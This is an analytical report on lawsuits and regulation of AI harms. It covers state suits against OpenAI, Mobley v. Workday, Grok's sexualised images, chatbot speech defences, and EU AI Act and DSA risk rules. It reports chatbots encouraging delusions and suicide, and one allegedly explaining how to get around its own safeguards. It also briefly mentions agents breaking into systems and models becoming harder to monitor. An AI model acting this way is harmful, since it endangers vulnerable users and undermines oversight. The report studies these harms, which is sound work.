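On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Oregon followed in November, seeking at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

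*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight states' October complaints against OpenAI. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The harms they cite include encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, and help with suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The complaints are not the result of eight independent investigations, since the states share the same lawyers and long passages are identical.

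The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, so their case depends largely on what OpenAI knew and what it told its customers. They could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would be weaker evidence about health than the headlines would probably suggest. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and that some also want limits on self-improving AI.

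In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and asked for policies that cover the whole industry. OpenAI was describing its current product, but many of the alleged harms happened before it added these features.

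#### What courts have disclosed and decided

The most important disclosure so far may come from a case over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, and a California judge has now ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them secret. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions an earlier magazine report that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards. Readers can check that claim once the logs are public.

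OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for violence by users. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so a court could accept it without deciding whether the conversations made the attack more likely.

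Some early rulings are temporary and do not settle whether the allegations are true. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. The order lasted until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge can grant such an order when the danger is urgent, before anyone has proved the allegation.

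### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software from Workday, which serves employers worldwide, and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which led him to suspect that no person had read his application. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

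According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not recruit candidates. But it found that Mobley could plausibly argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their own job of rejecting and advancing applicants. If that reasoning is upheld, a vendor cannot avoid a suit merely by pointing out that the employer makes the hiring decision.

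In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 and over could join until March 2026. Workday had objected that notices might have to go to hundreds of millions of people. The law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights quotes Workday's figure of about 1.1 billion applications rejected through its system in the period at issue. That figure shows how widely the system was used, not whether it was biased, but if bias had caused one in a thousand of those rejections, it would have affected about 1.1 million applications.

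Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the judge's order of 6 March changed little, despite the amount of commentary it attracted. She explains that when a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge takes the allegations as true and considers only whether the law offers a remedy. According to the law firm Duane Morris, a further decision in June was not a ruling on the merits either.

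No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The case may be most useful for the records it uncovers. A plaintiff whose claim is allowed to proceed can demand a vendor's data, whereas researchers could study pymetrics only because the company agreed. The parties may settle before any of these records become public.

### Sexual images made by Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, posted the results in public replies, and women found sexual images of themselves under their own posts.

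The images were public, so outsiders could count them, unlike private conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The second figure implies only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group did not examine users' requests and could not say how many images were altered photographs of real people.

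In January 2026 X limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block such edits of real people. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of herself. The images are known to exist, and the legal dispute is about how much responsibility the developer and the platform share with the user who requested them.

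People could already make fake nudes with other tools, but X offered one on the same platform where users could share the images, and anyone could use it on a stranger's photograph within seconds.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

A developer sued over its chatbot's words can argue that the First Amendment protects those words. The leading case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, alleging that conversations with one of its characters had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company compared the conversations to those with characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

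In May 2025 the judge let most of the suit proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. But Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that this was only her view at an early stage of the case, and that she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. A Georgia state court had leaned the other way in a different case, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

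*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and argues that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. One defender of this position, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, says that creators should not face liability for harm that only "a tiny fraction of the audience" commits. That argument is strong for a novel, which is the same for every reader, but weaker for a chatbot that writes its replies for one distressed person and can respond to what he has just told it.

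In the same article, the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks points out that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A court could therefore treat chatbot output as speech in general and still hold a developer liable for particular replies. A broad ruling for developers would also make it harder for a state to dictate which political requests a model must refuse or fulfil.

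### What one case can establish

A well-documented case can show that a harm is possible and how it happened. If chat logs show that a chatbot proposed a delusion and the user resisted for a week before accepting it, the chatbot's influence is hard to deny. A trial that reports only averages can't provide such details, which a developer can use to find the safeguard that failed.

Lawsuits and incident reports can't show how often chatbots cause suicides. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Dozens of lawsuits are consistent with ChatGPT having caused a handful of deaths, or thousands that no family traced to it. It could even have prevented more deaths than it caused, and lawsuits wouldn't show this because a person who decides to live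 after a good conversation has no reason to sue.

The number of lawsuits against each company is a poor way to compare the safety of their products. Eight states suing OpenAI put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so it would attract many of the suits even if every chatbot were equally safe. Lawyers also choose clients with strong evidence and stories a jury will understand, and one successful claim encourages others like it.

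### Harms that never produce a case

Some harms are too thinly spread for any victim to prove. American civil courts usually ask whether it is more likely than not that the defendant caused the injury. If a product multiplies the risk of an outcome by R, the share of cases among its users that it caused is roughly:

1 − 1 ÷ R

A product that triples a risk causes about two thirds of the cases among its users, so a given victim's claim is more likely right than wrong. One that raises the risk by 5% causes about one case in 21. Without other evidence, such as a chat log, all of its victims would lose, even if it harmed more people in total because many more used it.

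Hiring works the same way. In the earlier example, where a tool passes 38% of women and 50% of men, 62 of every 100 women fail, and 12 of them would have passed at the men's rate. Each rejected woman has about a one in five chance of being among those 12, but she doesn't know this because she sees only her own rejection and not the pass rates. Mobley could point to an unusually long run of rejections and a suspicious time stamp, but most applicants in the pymetrics records had applied only once.

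People are even less likely to complain about steering, because they seldom notice it. If a chatbot makes someone slightly lonelier, she will probably blame herself or her job. A family downwind of a data centre's generators can't tell which asthma attack the exhaust caused. These harms could be larger in total than those that reach the courts, but they will appear only in records or experiments that compare groups of people.

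## How companies and regulators assess these risks

Before a company releases a model, someone must decide whether its risks are acceptable, usually on incomplete and conflicting evidence. Two European Union laws regulate that decision. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess *systemic risks*, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to do the same. The two laws use different tests for systemic risk. Separate rules cover employers and public agencies that use models to sort people, and the main European ones will not apply until December 2027.

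### Two tests for systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
2. it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
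3. it can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance because it has a great many users.

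The Digital Services Act doesn't define systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 lists four groups of risks that a company must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and those related to gender-based violence.

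The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, however simple their technology. Because these duties depend on the number of users, the risks include discrimination, limits on speech and damage to health. Under the AI Act, each of these harms would also have to be specific to the most advanced models to count as a systemic risk. Neither law would have covered pymetrics, whose small classifiers assessed 3.4 million people, because the company supplied neither a general-purpose model nor a platform of that size.

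ChatGPT now falls under both laws. In August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal, or three and a half times the threshold. Burges Salmon explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it is a generative AI system that can also search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include risk assessments, yearly independent audits and access to data for approved researchers.

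It is less clear which conversations the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. A user could talk to ChatGPT about suicide for hours without it searching the web. A vendor that sends CVs to an OpenAI model through a programming interface is not using the search function either, so the designation probably doesn't help rejected applicants.

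### Hiring discrimination under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025, asks developers to identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them if necessary, and monitor the model after release. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the Act. According to CSET (2025), Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support.

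Suppose a developer is about to release a model that other companies will probably build into software for screening CVs. Its staff have read the audit by Bone and colleagues, in which post-training made models less likely to choose older applicants.

The developer starts by compiling a list of risks that might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives examples to draw on, including risks to non-discrimination, freedom of expression and public mental health. The developer then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Four risks are exempt from this sorting, because Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to assess them:

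- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Harmful manipulation might include an assistant that someone has deliberately set to sway users' opinions. The category fits accidental slant in a model's answers less well, because the Code describes the risk as "strategic distortion".

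Hiring discrimination isn't one of the four, so the developer has to judge whether it is specific to the most advanced models. GPT-3.5 and many small models also treat applicants differently by race, sex or age, which suggests that it isn't. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different developers, so the risk that the same applicant is rejected everywhere may grow with capability. If the developer decides that the risk is not systemic, the remaining steps don't apply to it. The developer must still explain in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how it identified risks, and the Office could challenge the decision.

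If the developer keeps the risk on its list, it must write scenarios, such as one in which five vendors build on the model and a 55-year-old faces the same penalty at each. It must also gather outside evidence, test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The choice of test matters because the rate of systemic rejection in the audit by Bone and colleagues depended heavily on the format.

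The estimate also depends on how widely employers use the model. Suppose vendors use it to screen 10 million applications a year in the EU, 40% of them from older people, and it passes older applicants 3 percentage points less often than equally qualified younger ones. About 120,000 applications a year would fail because of age. If vendors screen only 1 million applications, the figure is 12,000. The developer may not know which figure is closer, because the vendors hold the records. The Code also accepts an estimate in words, such as "moderate", so two careful companies could describe the same facts differently.

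Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Such tiers suit weapons risks, because a model becomes more dangerous as it can guide a novice through more of the work. Bias doesn't increase in tiers like these, and the Code allows other criteria for risks outside the four. The developer could, for example, require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in every occupation it tests.

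However, the Code does not prescribe a ratio of 0.8 or separate tests for each occupation. The developer could propose a single pooled ratio, which can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. The developer would have to justify the choice, add a safety margin and record its criteria in a document called a framework. CSET points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from relaxing the standard just before a release.

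If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It could train the model to refuse to rank applicants, but vendors might then switch to another model with the same bias. It could also edit the model's internal state, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and sex but not for age. It would then have to test the fix with realistic prompts, where simple instructions not to discriminate failed.

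After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and give outside evaluators free access to it, including to a version with few safeguards. The Code specifically requires monitoring within the developer's own products. For products made by others, it suggests methods such as feedback forms and cooperation with researchers. These methods would probably miss a 3-point age penalty, because no recruiter or applicant would notice it. Finding systemic rejection would require linking one person's results across several vendors, which the Code doesn't require.

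The company that wants to sell the model makes most of these judgments itself. To limit the conflict of interest, the Code suggests that the executive who monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing these responsibilities. Separating the roles may help, but the executive still needs a way to decide what level of discrimination is too high.

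### The dispute over fundamental rights

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, describe how the third draft of the Code moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, which also contained risks to freedom of expression and public health. The final text is somewhat stricter because it requires developers to draw on these examples when they compile their lists, but a developer can still conclude that none of them is systemic.

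In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting argue from the wording of the Act that the link to the most advanced capabilities is the core of its definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models.

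Critics reply that the Act's introductory text lists bias and discrimination among the risks, and that it describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capability. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the draft required each risk to stem from what made a model advanced, when the model already had to be advanced enough to fall under the rules. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the Act's lead negotiators also wrote to the Commission that risks to rights can result from wide adoption alone.

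R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates the problem. DeepSeek says R1 used too little computation to reach the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because it has many users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue that, under the third draft, DeepSeek would not have had to address the model's bias even if the Commission had designated it. It would be odd to regulate a model because many people use it but leave out the risks that depend on how many people use it.

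Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of "specific". The strictest requires a whole category of risk to be unique to advanced models. Hardly any risks meet that test, since older models can also help with cyberattacks, for example. The loosest covers nearly every risk, because it only requires the risk to come from a capability that advanced models have, such as writing text. They think the law supports a middle reading, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. They would prefer to remove the requirement that risks be specific, partly because a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced when a better one appears, even if people use it as much as before.

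On the middle reading, they conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. The argument about wider use is doubtful for hiring. An employer sorting a million CVs has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, and pymetrics did much the same job with simple classifiers. The evidence that accurate models share errors supports the conclusion better, although it comes from tests and simulations rather than real hiring.

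The drafters also argued that other laws handle risks to rights better. The Center for Democracy & Technology replies that those laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, apply to whoever supplies or uses the finished product. A supplier has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. A vendor that rents a model can't retrain it, so nobody may be responsible for removing a bias that began in post-training.

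A third argument for the narrow list was that companies could more easily comply with a Code that resembled the safety frameworks many of them already had. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter about the third draft, answers that this perpetuates an omission in frameworks such as Meta's and Google's, which left out bias. The critics are right on this point, because a company's past practice is weak evidence of what a new law requires.

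The drafters have a good case on the wording, because "specific to" must exclude something. But that doesn't mean the compulsory list should contain only four risks, and standard tests for discrimination would cost a developer little compared with training a frontier model. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission, so it could add such tests without waiting for a change in the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum elected one of the critics, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, as co-chair in November 2026.

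### Reporting deaths and other serious harm

The Code is stricter about health and rights after harm has occurred. If a model's involvement led to a death, the developer must report it to the AI Office within 10 days of learning of that involvement. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The same deadlines apply when the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

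The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the model was involved. The developer updates it at least every four weeks while the case is open, and sends a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the case. The AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay", so the exact deadlines bind only signatories.

Which suicides a developer must report depends largely on what counts as a reasonable likelihood. At the worldwide suicide rate, more than 14,000 of ChatGPT's 159 million search users in the EU would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT affected none of them. OpenAI will never hear about most of these deaths. The parents of Adam Raine sued four months after he died. If a developer first learns of a death from a lawsuit like theirs, the ten-day reporting period starts then. Reports to the AI Office will therefore have some of the same gaps as lawsuits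 and incident databases, though they should include details from the company's own logs.

Discrimination fits this system poorly because it often has no date or identifiable victim. Someone would have to connect a statistical gap in a developer's test to real decisions before it could count as a breach of the law.

### What the EU has enforced so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also opened a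 channel for whistleblowers and a complaint tool that anyone can use.

The Commission's publicly known follow-up is about security. According to Uuk, in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These priorities are reasonable after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Health may get more attention later, since the Advisory Forum is considering whether to advise on AI companions.

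### What company reports contain

Developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A *framework* describes which test results would make the company delay a release or add safeguards. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and reports how it did on a range of tests. A company can therefore publish a poor result on bias in a system card even if no rule requires it to delay the release or add safeguards in response.

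The system cards for GPT-5 and Claude 4 both include BBQ, a widely used bias test. A question might describe an older and a younger person and ask which is forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. A model passes if it answers that it can't tell. Closed commercial models do well even on a harder version that only implies a person's group, so employers can learn little from a good score. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet still showed racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, which is much closer to how an employer would use them.

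Companies' reports on speech risks mostly cover political slant. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. It had said a few months earlier that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, so this rate could mean up to 250,000 slanted answers daily. Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite sides of American debates. Both companies' tests focus on American politics and would miss the unequal treatment of foreign governments that the Oversight Board found.

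OpenAI has gone further on health. When it published its figures on distressed users, it also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. This is an improvement that the Code's list of four risks did not require. But the tests grade the model's replies and don't track what happens to users, and OpenAI did not set a score in the announcement below which it would not release a model.

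The reports that developers send to the AI Office have to be more detailed than system cards. They must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, include sample inputs and outputs from the tests, and list the topics on which the developer intends the model to refuse. The Office could compare several companies' lists to check whether the same limits on speech apply across the market. The public may never see these lists, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit because it prevents outsiders from checking how companies reached their decisions.

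Platforms publish their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. An early analysis of the first round, cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that companies wrote mainly about harmful content from users and neglected the design of their own services, including their algorithms. A report on ChatGPT with the same focus would be of little use, since the system itself generates the answers. The first platforms published their assessments about 15 months after their duties began, because the law lets companies wait for the audit. On the same schedule, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in spring 2028.

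### European rules for employers and public agencies

The AI Act classifies recruitment software and systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks and examine their data for bias. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using the system, keep its logs and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley.

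The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and other support were not ready, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. Applicants would have gained little from rules that employers did not know how to follow. But the delay lets employers use large models to screen people for another year without these duties, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. National authorities may not be ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for supervision, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

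Public bodies and certain private organisations, such as banks that score borrowers, will also have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Barcelona's employment agency would have to carry out an assessment, and Amsterdam probably would too if it revived its welfare model, but a supermarket chain that screens job applicants would not. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

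An assessment before use would not have caught the main problem in Amsterdam, where the bias changed direction only when the city applied the model to new cases. The Act requires organisations to update the assessment if relevant circumstances change, but they would need to keep measuring outcomes to notice such a change.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. This should make such measurement easier, because a lack of data on race or sex hampered the studies of pymetrics, Jobindex and Barcelona. Legal permission removes one obstacle, but applicants may still choose not to disclose this information.

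### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help a rejected applicant sue. The audits don't cover disability or age, the trait for which Bone and colleagues found the most consistent penalty. An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at any one of them.

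Few employers seem to have published audits. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition, and those with bad audit results have an obvious reason to decide that their tools don't.

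New York City has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have not been told about, so a law of this kind needs inspections.

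### Federal and state rules in the United States

No federal law requires employers to audit hiring models. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which are based on unequal outcomes, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate impact goes further. In December 2025 Trump told the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

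Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. This may prove especially useful because it preserves records for plaintiffs and regulators to examine. Under the same rules, a court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it, and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that also covers housing and lending decisions, but postponed it in 2025.

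Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, these companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will need careful interpretation, since a company may report more referrals because it has more users or has become better at recognising distress.

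A separate California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A thousand suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations would not meet this definition, because they would not be a single incident.
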